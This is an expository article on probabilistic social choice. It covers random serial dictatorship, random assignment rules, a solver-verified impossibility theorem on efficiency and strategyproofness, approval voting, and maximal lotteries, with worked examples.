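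Giving both c and d a chance is wasteful, although choosing either one for certain is not. Voters 1 and 4 have c among their favourites, and voters 2 and 3 have d. An even lottery between c and d gives every voter a favourite half the time, and so does one between a and b. But when voters 3 and 4 miss their favourites, the lottery between c and d gives them their worst alternative, while the one between a and b doesn't.

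Random serial dictatorship is SD-efficient when all rankings are strict, since it then coincides with random dictatorship. According to Brandl and colleagues, it is also SD-efficient with three or fewer alternatives. They prove that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral scheme is both SD-efficient and even weakly strategyproof.

### Easy to run, hard to calculate

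A group can run the rule by shuffling the ballots and working through the pile. Finding each alternative's exact probability is much harder. Twenty voters have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, too many to check one by one.

Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship*, proved that computing the alternatives' probabilities of winning is #P-complete. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as how many orders of the voters elect alternative a, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. This is strong evidence that no algorithm can compute the probabilities in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The result holds even if every ballot only divides the alternatives into good and bad.

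The proof turns another hard counting problem into an election. Take n sets of items, and let xⱼ be the number of ways to choose j of the sets so that together they contain every item. The alternatives are the items and one more, a. For each set, there is a voter who dislikes exactly the items in it. There are also k opponents of a, who dislike only a.

A voter who represents a set always keeps a and strikes out the items in the set. An opponent strikes out a if any item is left. So a wins exactly when the voters before the first opponent have already struck out every item, which means that their sets together contain all the items. The number of orders that elect a is therefore the sum over j of

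xⱼ · j! · k · (n + k − j − 1)!

Here j! is the number of ways to arrange the voters before the first opponent, k is the number of possible first opponents, and the last factor is the number of ways to arrange everyone else. For example, suppose there are two items and three sets, one containing only the first item, one containing only the second and one containing both. Then x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 1. With one opponent, a wins in 2 + 6 + 6 = 14 of the 24 orders.

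A fast way to compute a's probability for k = 1, 2, …, n would give n independent linear equations in the n unknowns xⱼ. Solving these equations would solve the original counting problem.

A simple procedure determines whether an alternative *a* can win at all. At each step, a voter who has *a* among their favourites of the remaining alternatives goes next. If voters remain but none of them fits this description, *a* can't win. This works because moving such a voter forward in an order that elects *a* never stops *a* from winning. *Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz and Mestre, 2014) also gives efficient ways to compute the exact probabilities when there are few alternatives or few different types of ballot.

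The difficulty of computing the probabilities hardly matters to a group that only wants to draw a winner. It matters more to a group that uses the probabilities to divide time or money, because it needs the actual numbers. Sampling usually gives a good approximation, since 10,000 random orders normally put each estimate within about one percentage point of the true probability.

### Handing out objects

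Economists have mostly studied the rule as a way to give out objects, and in that setting they also call it random priority. Ties in people's preferences are then unavoidable if each person cares only about what they receive. For example, ten people can occupy ten rooms in 3,628,800 ways, and each person is indifferent among the 362,880 in which they have their favourite room.

To assign rooms, the organiser draws a random order, and each person in turn takes their favourite among the remaining rooms. Each choice rules out every allocation that gives that person a different room. Universities often assign dormitory rooms this way. Amsterdam uses the rule to place students in secondary schools (Basteck 2025, *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*), and New York City used it in the third round of its student placement (Manea 2009).

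Suppose person 1 ranks three rooms a, b, c, person 2 ranks them b, a, c, and person 3 ranks them a, c, b. The six orders give:

| Order | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | b | c |
| 2, 1, 3 | a | b | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | c | b | a |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | b | a |
| 3, 1, 2 | b | c | a |

The organiser could instead give everyone a random room and let them trade. Each person points to the owner of the room they like best, who may be themselves. At least one cycle forms, in which each person points to the next. Everyone in a cycle takes the room they chose and leaves, and the others point again among the remaining owners. This is David Gale's top trading cycles procedure. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 1998 that it gives the same lottery over allocations as random serial dictatorship, a result that Donald Knuth found independently.

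In the example, suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 start with c, a and b. Persons 2 and 3 swap, and person 1 keeps c. If they start with b, c and a instead, all three keep what they have. Over all six possible starts, the three allocations in the table come up three times, twice and once, as they do under random serial dictatorship. Drawing the order of choice at random therefore gives the same probabilities as drawing the initial owners at random and letting them trade.

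Basteck describes a more general result by Sophie Bade. Randomly assigning people to the roles in any deterministic rule that is efficient, strategyproof and *non-bossy* yields random serial dictatorship. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change what others get without changing what they get themselves.

### The probabilistic serial rule

The lottery can be wasteful here too. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) gives an example in which two people rank four rooms a, b, c, d, and two others rank them b, a, d, c. Under random serial dictatorship, each person gets their first choice with probability 5/12, their second with 1/12, their third with 5/12 and their last with 1/12. If someone in the first pair traded their 1/12 chance of b for the 1/12 chance of a held by someone in the second pair, both would gain. Both would also gain if the first person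 traded their 1/12 chance of d for the second person's 1/12 chance of c. After all such trades, each person would get their first choice with probability 1/2 and their third with probability 1/2.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's probabilistic serial rule produces this better lottery. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2026) describes the rule in terms of eating. Everyone starts eating their favourite object at the same speed. When an object is gone, those who were eating it move on to their favourite of the objects that remain. The share of an object that a person eats is their probability of receiving it. In the four-person example, each pair finishes its favourite room halfway through and then shares its third choice.

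The probabilistic serial rule is always SD-efficient, but it is not strategyproof. In the three-person example, persons 1 and 3 share a while person 2 eats b alone, until person 1 joins in halfway. Person 2 gets b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If person 2 pretends to prefer a to b, all three eat a first, and persons 1 and 2 then split b equally. Person 2 now gets b with probability 1/2, a with 1/3 and c with 1/6. If person 2 values b at 1, a at 0.9 and c at 0, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.75 to 0.8. Under random serial dictatorship, the same lie would only shift a probability of 1/3 from b to a.

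Which rule is better depends partly on the number of participants. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, cite a proof by Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima that random serial dictatorship approaches SD-efficiency in large markets. Even in large markets, random serial dictatorship can be ex ante inefficient because it ignores how strongly people prefer one object to another.

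### Envy and empty places

A person can prefer someone else's lottery to their own under random serial dictatorship. In the three-person example, suppose person 1 values a at 1, b at almost 1 and c at 0. Person 1 gets a or b in four of the six orders, but person 2 gets b in five. Person 1 therefore values person 2's lottery about 5/4 times as much as their own. Under the probabilistic serial rule, person 1 would value both lotteries at about 3/4.

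This can happen even under a strategyproof rule. If person 1 submitted person 2's ranking, the two would compete for b, and each would get it only half the time.

In *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) proved that the ratio never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. So a person's own lottery is always worth at least 71% of what anyone else's is worth to them. Earlier examples had shown that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to √2.

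A bound of 2 is much easier to prove. Pair each order in which person 1 comes before person 2 with the order in which the two swap places. In the first order, person 1 values their own object at least as much as the one person 2 gets later. They also value it at least as much as the object person 2 gets in the other order, because person 2 then chooses from the same objects that person 1 had. Over the two orders, person 2's objects are therefore worth at most twice as much to person 1 as person 1's own. The rule cannot avoid some envy, since it is strategyproof and ex post efficient, and *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) shows that no rule with both properties is envy-free.

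If people may refuse some objects, random serial dictatorship can sometimes leave an object unassigned even though someone who would accept it sometimes gets nothing. In an example by Basteck and Ehlers, person 1 accepts only a or c, person 2 only b or c, and persons 3 and 4 only b or a, with the preferred object listed first. With probability 1/6, persons 1 and 2 choose first and take a and b, and nobody takes c. Also with probability 1/6, the other three take everything before person 1's turn. A planner could in principle give person 1 the unused probability of c, so that person 1 always gets something. But Basteck and Ehlers prove that every ex post efficient and strategyproof rule that gives people with identical rankings the same lottery sometimes wastes at least this much.

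### Is it the only rule of its kind?

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, with three people and three objects, random serial dictatorship is the only rule that is ex post efficient and strategyproof and gives people with identical rankings the same lottery. For more than two decades, nobody knew whether this was true for every number of people.

In *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023) turned a slightly stronger conjecture into a question about a system of linear equations. The system already has more than five million unknowns with four people. They had earlier reported a computer proof for up to five people, but withdrew it because they doubted their program.

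The conjecture is false. Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, found other rules with the same three properties for every case with at least five people and five objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, settled the remaining cases. Random serial dictatorship is the only rule with the three properties when there are at most three people, with any number of objects, or exactly four people and four objects. In every other case with at least two objects, other rules also have them.

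With four people and two rooms, one alternative is easy to check by hand. Assume that everyone would rather have either room than none. Under random serial dictatorship, a person's chances depend on how many people, including themselves, share their favourite:

| People with this favourite | Chance of favourite room | Chance of other room |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
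| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

A modified rule differs from random serial dictatorship only when two people favour each room. It then draws one person from each pair and gives them their favourite. Everyone's chance of their favourite rises from 5/12 to 1/2, and nobody gets the room they like less. The new rule is still strategyproof. Each person has a 1/2 chance of getting a room whatever they report, so a lie can only shift probability between the two rooms. Lying cuts the chance of getting the true favourite from 1/4 to 0 when all four people share that favourite, from 1/3 to 0 when three do, from 1/2 to 1/6 when two do, and from 1/2 to 1/4 when only the liar favours it.

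So random serial dictatorship isn't always the best that strategyproofness allows. But Basteck and Ehlers prove that, in problems where every person receives an object, no other strategyproof and *boundedly invariant* rule is at least as good for everyone at every profile and sometimes better. A rule is boundedly invariant if a person who changes their ranking only below some object doesn't affect anyone's chance of getting that object.

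Basteck shows that a stronger condition, *probabilistic monotonicity*, does single out random serial dictatorship when combined with ex post efficiency and equal treatment of people with identical rankings. The condition requires that an allocation's probability not fall when people's preferences change, as long as no one ranks any new objects above the one they get in that allocation. When voters rank all outcomes strictly, probabilistic monotonicity is equivalent to strategyproofness, so Basteck presents the theorem as a counterpart to Gibbard's result on random dictatorship.

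However, this condition also excludes the better rule for two rooms. Suppose all four people prefer a. By equal treatment, the allocation that gives a to person 1 and b to person 2 has probability 1/12. If persons 3 and 4 switch to preferring b, they still get nothing in this allocation, so nobody's view of it has changed and the condition requires its probability to stay at 1/12. The better rule lowers it to zero to give b to someone who prefers it.

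Pycia and Troyan offer a more practical reason to favour random serial dictatorship. A procedure is *obviously strategyproof* if, whenever someone has to choose, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of any other choice. A person who picks from the remaining rooms in public can see this at once, because they get the room they pick. With equal numbers of people and objects, Pycia and Troyan prove that every obviously strategyproof, efficient and symmetric procedure leads to the same lottery as random serial dictatorship. Random serial dictatorship is itself obviously strategyproof only if people choose in turn. Amsterdam's students submit their rankings in advance, so honesty is still their best strategy, but it is not obvious in this sense.

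## The conflict between efficiency, fairness and strategyproofness

Random serial dictatorship treats all voters and all alternatives alike, and voters can never gain by misreporting their preferences. But when ballots contain ties, it can return an inefficient lottery. Brandl and colleagues proved that no anonymous and neutral scheme is both SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof when there are at least four voters and four alternatives and ballots may contain ties.

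So under any scheme that is SD-efficient and fair in this sense, there is a profile with a lie that would benefit a voter whatever their utilities. A voter who knows the other ballots can recognize such a lie without knowing how strongly they themselves prefer one alternative to another.

The theorem assumes a weaker form of strategyproofness than Gibbard's results do, but it requires a stronger efficiency condition and must allow ties in voters' rankings. If all rankings are strict, uniform random dictatorship meets all four conditions. If the efficiency condition is weakened to ex post efficiency, random serial dictatorship meets all four even with ties.

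Asking voters for utilities instead of rankings doesn't avoid the impossibility. Suppose a scheme that uses utilities were anonymous, neutral, ex ante efficient and strategyproof. We could apply it to rankings by converting each ranking into utilities in a fixed way that depends only on the alternatives' positions. A lottery that dominated the result would also be better under these utilities, and a lie that benefited a voter under every utility function would also benefit the voter under these. The converted scheme would therefore be anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof, which the theorem rules out.

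### Dropping one condition at a time

Without SD-efficiency, random serial dictatorship meets the other three conditions. Without weak strategyproofness, maximal lotteries do.

If anonymity is not required, a serial dictatorship with a fixed order of voters is both SD-efficient and strategyproof. It is SD-efficient because the first voter is certain to get a favourite, so any lottery that dominated the result could contain only this voter's favourites. The second voter is certain to get one they like best among those, so the same argument applies to them, and so on down the order.

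Nobody has found a scheme that fails only neutrality, so that condition may be unnecessary.

Random serial dictatorship is SD-efficient when there are at most three alternatives, or when there are at most three voters and at most five alternatives.

### Turning the question into inequalities

Proving the theorem for four voters and four alternatives also proves it for larger elections. Suppose, for example, that a scheme for ten voters and seven alternatives met all the conditions. Four voters could use it to choose among four alternatives by adding three alternatives that they all rank last and six voters who are indifferent among all seven. An SD-efficient scheme gives the three added alternatives zero probability, and the other properties carry over to the smaller election.

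There are 75 ways to rank four alternatives if ties are allowed, so four voters can produce 75⁴, or 31,640,625, profiles. Anonymity and neutrality make profiles equivalent if they differ only in who cast which ballot or in the names of the alternatives, which leaves 60,865 profiles. For each one, a scheme has four unknown probabilities, one each for a, b, c and d.

The profile at which random serial dictatorship gives a and b 7/24 each is a good example. If we write tied alternatives together, its ballots are

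ac, bd; bd, ac; ad, b, c; and bc, a, d.

Let p be the lottery for this profile, and q the lottery if voter 1 breaks the tie at the top and submits a, c, bd. The conditions then become:

| Condition | Constraint |
|---|---|
| p is a lottery | p(a) + p(b) + p(c) + p(d) = 1, with no negative values |
| Anonymity and neutrality | p(a) = p(b) and p(c) = p(d) |
| SD-efficiency | p(c) = 0 or p(d) = 0 |
| Voter 1, whose true ranking is ac, bd, can't gain by submitting a, c, bd | q(a) + q(c) ≤ p(a) + p(c) |
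| Voter 1, whose true ranking is a, c, bd, can't gain by submitting ac, bd | q(a) > p(a), or q(a) + q(c) > p(a) + p(c), or both pairs are equal |

The symmetry constraint holds because exchanging a with b and c with d swaps voter 1's ballot with voter 2's and voter 3's with voter 4's. The efficiency constraint holds because giving both c and d positive probability is inefficient, as it was under random serial dictatorship. The last constraint contains "or" because weak strategyproofness allows a lie to improve one of the two totals if it worsens the other.

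The symmetry and efficiency constraints imply that p gives probability 1/2 each to a and b and zero to c and d. The fourth row then requires q(a) + q(c) to be at most 1/2. This rules out the first two options in the last row, so q(a) is 1/2 and q(c) is zero. The values at one profile restrict those at the next, and the theorem holds because these restrictions eventually contradict each other.

### The solver and the proof assistant

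To find the contradiction, Brandl and colleagues used an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any numbers satisfy a set of inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The full problem was too large, so they started from the profile above and added only profiles that voters could reach through small lies. They measured the size of a lie by counting one for each tie made or broken between two alternatives and two for each pair swapped. With three successive lies of sizes up to 1, 2 and 2, the constraints had a solution. With four, of sizes up to 1, 2, 1 and 2, the solver found a contradiction within minutes. The conflict therefore arises even if no lie is larger than a single swap.

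The researchers then had the solver remove constraints until removing any more would have eliminated the contradiction. This left 94 constraints on 47 profiles, not counting the requirement that each result be a lottery. Three other solvers confirmed that no numbers satisfy all of them.

The solvers could not detect errors in the program that wrote the constraints, so the researchers tested the program by using it to reproduce several known theorems. To check the argument fully, they translated it into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that breaks each proof into elementary logical steps and verifies every one. *The Incompatibility of SD-Efficiency and SD-Strategy-Proofness* (Eberl, 2016) describes this version, which has about 400 lines and also covers the translation into constraints and the extension to larger elections, which the solvers had not checked. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof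 Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) uses a similar combination of solver and proof assistant for rules that return a collective ranking instead of a winner.

### A proof to check by hand

The first readable version of the proof took 14 pages. Brandt and Lederer later found one that needs only 13 profiles and fits on two pages. With the letters and the order of voters changed to match the example above, the profiles are:

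| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ac, bd | bd, ac | ad, b, c | bc, a, d | a and b, 1/2 each |
| 2 | ac, bd | bd, ac | ad, b, c | b, ac, d | b at least 1/2, c zero |
| 3 | ac, bd | bd, ac | d, a, bc | b, ac, d | b at least 1/2, c zero |
| 4 | ac, bd | bd, ac | d, a, bc | b, c, ad | b and d, 1/2 each |
| 5 | ac, bd | bd, c, a | d, a, bc | b, c, ad | only b or d can win |
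| 6 | c, ad, b | bd, c, a | d, a, bc | b, c, ad | only b or d can win |
| 7 | cd, b, a | ab, d, c | ad, bc | bc, ad | b and d, 1/2 each |
| 8 | ac, d, b | bd, c, a | ad, bc | bc, ad | c and d, 1/2 each |
| 9 | cd, b, a | bd, c, a | ad, bc | bc, ad | d for certain |
| 10 | cd, b, a | bd, c, a | ad, bc | b, c, ad | d for certain |
| 11 | cd, b, a | bd, c, a | d, a, bc | b, c, ad | d for certain |
| 12 | c, ad, b | bd, c, a | ad, bc | b, c, ad | d for certain |
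| 13 | c, ad, b | bd, c, a | ad, bc | bc, ad | d for certain |

We already know the lottery for profile 1. In profile 2, c can't win, because every voter likes a at least as much as c and voter 3 likes a more. Alternative b must have probability at least 1/2, because otherwise voter 4 would gain by submitting their ballot from profile 1. In profile 3, a and d can have a combined probability of at most 1/2, because otherwise voter 3 would gain in profile 2 by submitting their ballot from profile 3. Since c still can't win, b again has probability at least 1/2.

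Profile 4 looks the same if we swap the names of b and d and those of a and c, so b and d have equal chances. If b had less than 1/2, voter 4 would gain by returning to profile 3, so b and d get 1/2 each. In profile 5, voter 2 could return to profile 4 and be sure of b or d, so the rule must also choose b or d when voter 2 reports honestly. Voter 1 likes b and d least in profile 5, so a and c must have no chance in profile 6, since otherwise voter 1 would gain by moving there.

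Profiles 7 and 8 are copies of profile 1 with the alternatives renamed. By misreporting their preferences in profile 9, voter 2 could move to profile 7 and be sure of b or d, and voter 1 could move to profile 8 and be sure of c or d. Strategyproofness requires that honest voting give both voters the same guarantees, and only d satisfies both, so d wins for certain. In profile 10, a can't win because no voter prefers it to d and some prefer d to it. If any alternative other than a or d could win there, voter 4 would gain by moving from profile 9 to profile 10, so d again wins for certain. In profile 11, d is voter 3's only favourite, and voter 3 could secure it by moving to profile 10, so d must win for certain there too.

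Profiles 6 and 11 differ only in voter 1's ballot. In profile 6, voter 1 ranks b last and could make d win for certain by moving to profile 11, so b must have no chance in profile 6 and d must win there for certain. By the same reasoning as before, d must then also win for certain in profiles 12 and 13. But in profile 13, voter 1 ranks c above d and can move to profile 8, where c and d each win with probability 1/2. This lie raises voter 1's expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking, so the scheme isn't weakly strategyproof.

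### Earlier theorems

The first results of this kind were about assigning objects to people. In 1990, Lin Zhou proved a conjecture by David Gale about rules that use people's reported utilities. If such a rule gives people with the same utilities the same expected utility, it can't be both ex ante efficient and strategyproof.

A market designed by Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gives up strategyproofness. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) describes how it works: everyone receives the same budget of artificial money and buys probabilities of getting each object, at prices that make demand equal supply. The result is efficient, and nobody envies anyone else's lottery. Zhou's theorem therefore implies that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their utilities.

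Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that there is a similar conflict when people report only rankings. No rule that treats people with identical rankings equally is both SD-efficient and strategyproof in Gibbard's sense. Random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule each satisfy only one of these two properties. Akshay-Kumar Katta and Jay Sethuraman showed in 2006 that even weak strategyproofness conflicts with SD-efficiency if people can be indifferent between objects and the rule must be envy-free. *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (2014) strengthened both results by proving them for a narrower range of preferences.

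These theorems also apply to voting, because an assignment problem is a special kind of election with ties. The 2018 theorem on voting doesn't carry over to assignment, since its proof uses ballots that can't arise from an assignment problem.

For voting in general, Haris Aziz, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2014 that the conflict exists for schemes that depend only on majority margins. This left out random dictatorship, which needs to know who ranks what first. In *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, Brandl and colleagues then covered every scheme that agrees with uniform random dictatorship whenever each voter has a single favourite. Their proof ends with the ballots

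c, ab, d; b, ac, d; a, d, bc; and b, c, a, d.

Each voter has a single favourite here, so b wins with probability 1/2 and a and c with 1/4 each. The earlier steps show that if voter 4 pretends to like b and c equally, b and c must each win with probability 1/2. The lie leaves b's chance unchanged and moves a's 1/4 chance to c, which voter 4 prefers to a. The 2018 theorem shows that the conflict doesn't depend on this link to random dictatorship.

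### What happens without neutrality

Without neutrality, a scheme could favour some alternatives by name, and the first step of both proofs would fail. In profile 1, for example, it could elect a for certain, which is SD-efficient because a is the only alternative that voters 1 and 3 both rank first. The solver's proof uses only part of the neutrality condition, but Brandt and Lederer's shorter proof still assumes it. Whether the impossibility holds without neutrality appears to be an open question.

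Aziz, Brandl and Brandt studied another way of comparing lotteries, in which voters first minimize the chance of their worst alternative, then that of their second worst, and so on. They showed that efficiency and strategyproofness then conflict even if neutrality is not required and rankings are strict. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) considers voters who prefer the lottery that is more likely to give them the better result. It proves that efficiency and strategyproofness conflict for anonymous and neutral schemes, and conjectures that they still conflict without neutrality.

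Brandt and Lederer also prove a result about *even-chance* schemes, which choose a shortlist and then draw the winner from it with equal probabilities. If there are at least three voters and three alternatives, and voters may rank alternatives as tied, every weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient even-chance scheme chooses only from the favourites of one or two fixed voters. The result holds without assuming anonymity or neutrality.

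Part of the proof shows why three voters can't each be sure of having a favourite on the shortlist. Suppose their true rankings are a, b, c; ab, c; and c, ab. Nobody prefers b to a, and voter 1 prefers a to b, so b can't win. The shortlist is therefore a and c, and one of voter 2's favourites wins with probability 1/2. If voter 2 submits b, c, a instead, b must also be on the shortlist, and the probability that a or b wins rises to 2/3.

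### Approval ballots

Voters often sort alternatives only into those they approve of and those they don't. Each voter then cares only about the total probability of the alternatives they approve of, and so can compare any two lotteries. Weak and strong strategyproofness become equivalent, as do SD-efficiency and ex ante efficiency. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) shows that results for this setting also apply to certain planning problems in which a computer must choose among several optimal solutions.

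Random serial dictatorship is efficient here with up to four voters. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) cites Conal Duddy's proof that ex post and ex ante efficiency coincide for groups of this size, but not for five or more voters.

Suppose five voters approve of a and c, a and d, b and c, b and d, and c alone. The table compares four rules by the chance that each voter gets an approved alternative:

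| Rule | a | b | c | d | Voters 1 and 3 | Voters 2 and 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 1/6 | 1/6 | 7/15 | 1/5 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1/10 | 1/10 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nash product | 0 | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Electing the alternative with the most approvals is efficient and strategyproof, but voters 2 and 4 get nothing.

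Random serial dictatorship guarantees each of n voters at least a 1/n chance of an alternative they approve, because each has a 1/n chance of going first. It is inefficient here because it gives a and b a chance. Moving their probability equally to c and d would raise voter 5's chance from 0.47 to 0.63 without changing the other four voters' chances. The conditional utilitarian rule gives each voter an equal share of the probability and assigns that share to whichever of the voter's approved alternatives has the most approvals overall. It is also strategyproof and wastes less in this example, but it still gives a and b a chance.

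The Nash product rule maximizes the product of the voters' chances of getting an alternative they approve. It is efficient and gives everyone a fair share, but voters can gain by hiding their approval of popular alternatives. If voter 1 leaves out c, the lottery becomes (1/3, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6), and voter 1's chance of getting a or c rises from 3/5 to 2/3. *Fair mixing* (2017) studies a family of efficient rules that each maximize a sum of concave functions of these chances. Of these rules, only the Nash product rule guarantees like-minded groups a chance proportional to their size, and all of them can be manipulated.

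Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Richard Stong studied this conflict in 2005 and left open how small a guarantee to each voter would be enough to cause it. In 2021, Brandl, Brandt, Dominik Peters and Christian Stricker proved that no efficient and strategyproof rule can always give every voter a positive chance, however small, of getting an alternative they approve of.

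## Maximal lotteries

Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof, but it can return a lottery that is not SD-efficient when ballots contain ties. Maximal lotteries are always SD-efficient and always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, but voters can sometimes gain by lying. Germain Kreweras described a version of the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail.

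The rule looks for a lottery that no alternative would beat, on average, in a majority vote. Let M be the matrix of majority margins, with the margin of x over y in row x and column y. A lottery p is maximal if every entry of pᵀM is at least zero. The entry for y is

Σ p(x) · M(x, y), summed over all alternatives x,

which is the average margin by which a winner drawn from p beats y. If no single alternative beats p on average, no lottery does either, because a lottery's expected margin against p is a weighted average of the margins of its alternatives.

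### A cycle with nine voters

Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, four rank b, c, a, and three rank c, a, b. Then a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 5:

| M | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| c | 5 | −3 | 0 |

The maximal lottery is (3/9, 5/9, 1/9). Its expected margins are

- against a: 5/9 · (−1) + 1/9 · 5 = 0
- against b: 3/9 · 1 + 1/9 · (−3) = 0
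- against c: 3/9 · (−5) + 5/9 · 3 = 0

When a is compared with the drawn winner, for example, an average of three voters prefer a and three prefer the drawn winner. The remaining three account for the cases in which the draw selects a itself, leaving no preference to count. Uniform random dictatorship would give the lottery (2/9, 4/9, 3/9), which b beats by an average of 7/9 of a vote.

No other lottery is maximal here. The three conditions require that p(b) ≤ 5p(c), 3p(c) ≤ p(a) and 5p(a) ≤ 3p(b). Together they give

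p(b) ≤ 5p(c) ≤ 5/3 · p(a) ≤ p(b),

so all of them must hold with equality. In any cycle of three alternatives, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here b has the best chance because c beats a by the largest margin.

In the earlier three-voter profile, where everyone ranks d second, d beats each of the other alternatives by one vote. The row of M for d therefore has no negative entry, so the lottery that picks d with certainty is maximal. Any lottery that gives another alternative a chance loses to d on average, so the maximal lottery rule always elects d. Random dictatorship never elects d in this profile, and the randomized Copeland rule elects it half the time.

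### Finding the lottery

Maximal lotteries are also the optimal strategies in a simple game. Two players each secretly name an alternative, and the player whose alternative loses a majority vote against the other pays the opponent the majority margin. A player who draws an alternative from a maximal lottery never loses on average, whatever the opponent names.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that such a strategy always exists. In any game of this kind with finitely many options, there is a value v such that the first player can guarantee an average gain of at least v, and the second can hold that average to at most v. The majority game has the same rules for both players, so if v were positive, both could guarantee an average gain, and if v were negative, each could force the other to lose on average. Neither is possible when one player's gain is the other's loss, so v is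 zero. The first player can therefore guarantee an average of at least zero, and a strategy that does so is a maximal lottery.

If the number of voters is odd and all rankings are strict, every margin between two alternatives is odd. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997 that the maximal lottery is then unique and gives positive probability to an odd number of alternatives. With an even number of voters, there can be several maximal lotteries. For example, if there are only two voters, and one prefers a to b while the other prefers b to a, every lottery between a and b is maximal, and the group needs a further rule, such as tossing a fair coin, to choose one.

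The probabilities in p must add up to one, none can be negative, and each entry of pᵀM must be at least zero. These conditions are all linear, so linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, finds a solution in polynomial time. The exact probabilities under random serial dictatorship are much harder to compute.

A group can approximate a maximal lottery without calculating anything. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a process that starts with an urn of balls, each labelled with an alternative. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, and the alternative they prefer becomes the group's decision. The voter then relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both balls back. Occasionally, someone relabels a random ball with a random alternative. Over many rounds, the share of decisions that go to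 each alternative comes close to its probability in a maximal lottery.

The lottery also doesn't need to involve many alternatives. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) shows that drawing uniformly at random from a short list is nearly as good. For any number of voters and alternatives, there is a list of roughly 160 entries, some possibly repeated, for which on average no more than 55% of voters prefer any given rival to the drawn winner.

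### Efficiency, clones and merged electorates

Maximal lotteries are SD-efficient even when ballots contain ties. Suppose a lottery q dominated a maximal lottery p for every voter, strictly for at least one. If we drew one alternative from each lottery, every voter would be at least as likely to prefer the one from q as the one from p, and some voter would be more likely to. Summed over the voters, these differences would give q a positive expected margin over p, which is impossible because p is maximal.

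The four-voter profile that exposed the waste in random serial dictatorship is a good test. Its ballots, with tied alternatives written together, are

ac, bd; bd, ac; ad, b, c; and bc, a, d.

Here a beats d by one vote, b beats c by one vote, and all other pairs tie. Any lottery that gives d positive probability loses to a on average, and any lottery that gives c positive probability loses to b. The maximal lotteries are therefore exactly the lotteries over a and b, including the fair coin toss.

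Like random dictatorship, the rule can miss a compromise that everyone prefers. In the earlier example, two voters have opposite rankings, but both would rather have b than an even chance of a or c. All margins are zero, so every lottery is maximal, including that even chance.

Clones are alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other, such as two versions of the same proposal. Suppose b is split into two versions, and five of the nine voters prefer the first. The chances of a and c stay at 3/9 and 1/9, the first version of b gets 5/9, and the second gets nothing. In general, clones share the original's probability in the proportions they would have if they were the only alternatives. Supporters of a losing alternative therefore gain nothing by nominating clones of it, whereas they can gain under the randomized Copeland rule.

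If two separate electorates have a maximal lottery in common, it is also maximal for the combined electorate. The margins of the two groups add up, so if pᵀM₁ and pᵀM₂ have no negative entries, neither does pᵀ(M₁ + M₂). This property, *population-consistency*, means that an organizer cannot overturn a result by merging groups that agree on it. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that no deterministic rule that always elects Condorcet winners has this property.

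### Two conditions that single out the rule

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that only maximal lotteries satisfy both population-consistency and the condition on clones, which they call *composition-consistency*. Their theorem covers rules that may return several lotteries in a tie, as long as ties are rare. The rules must also respond continuously to changes in the electorate and choose the better of two alternatives when all voters agree. A rule that returns only a set of tied winners, without probabilities, can't satisfy both consistency conditions.

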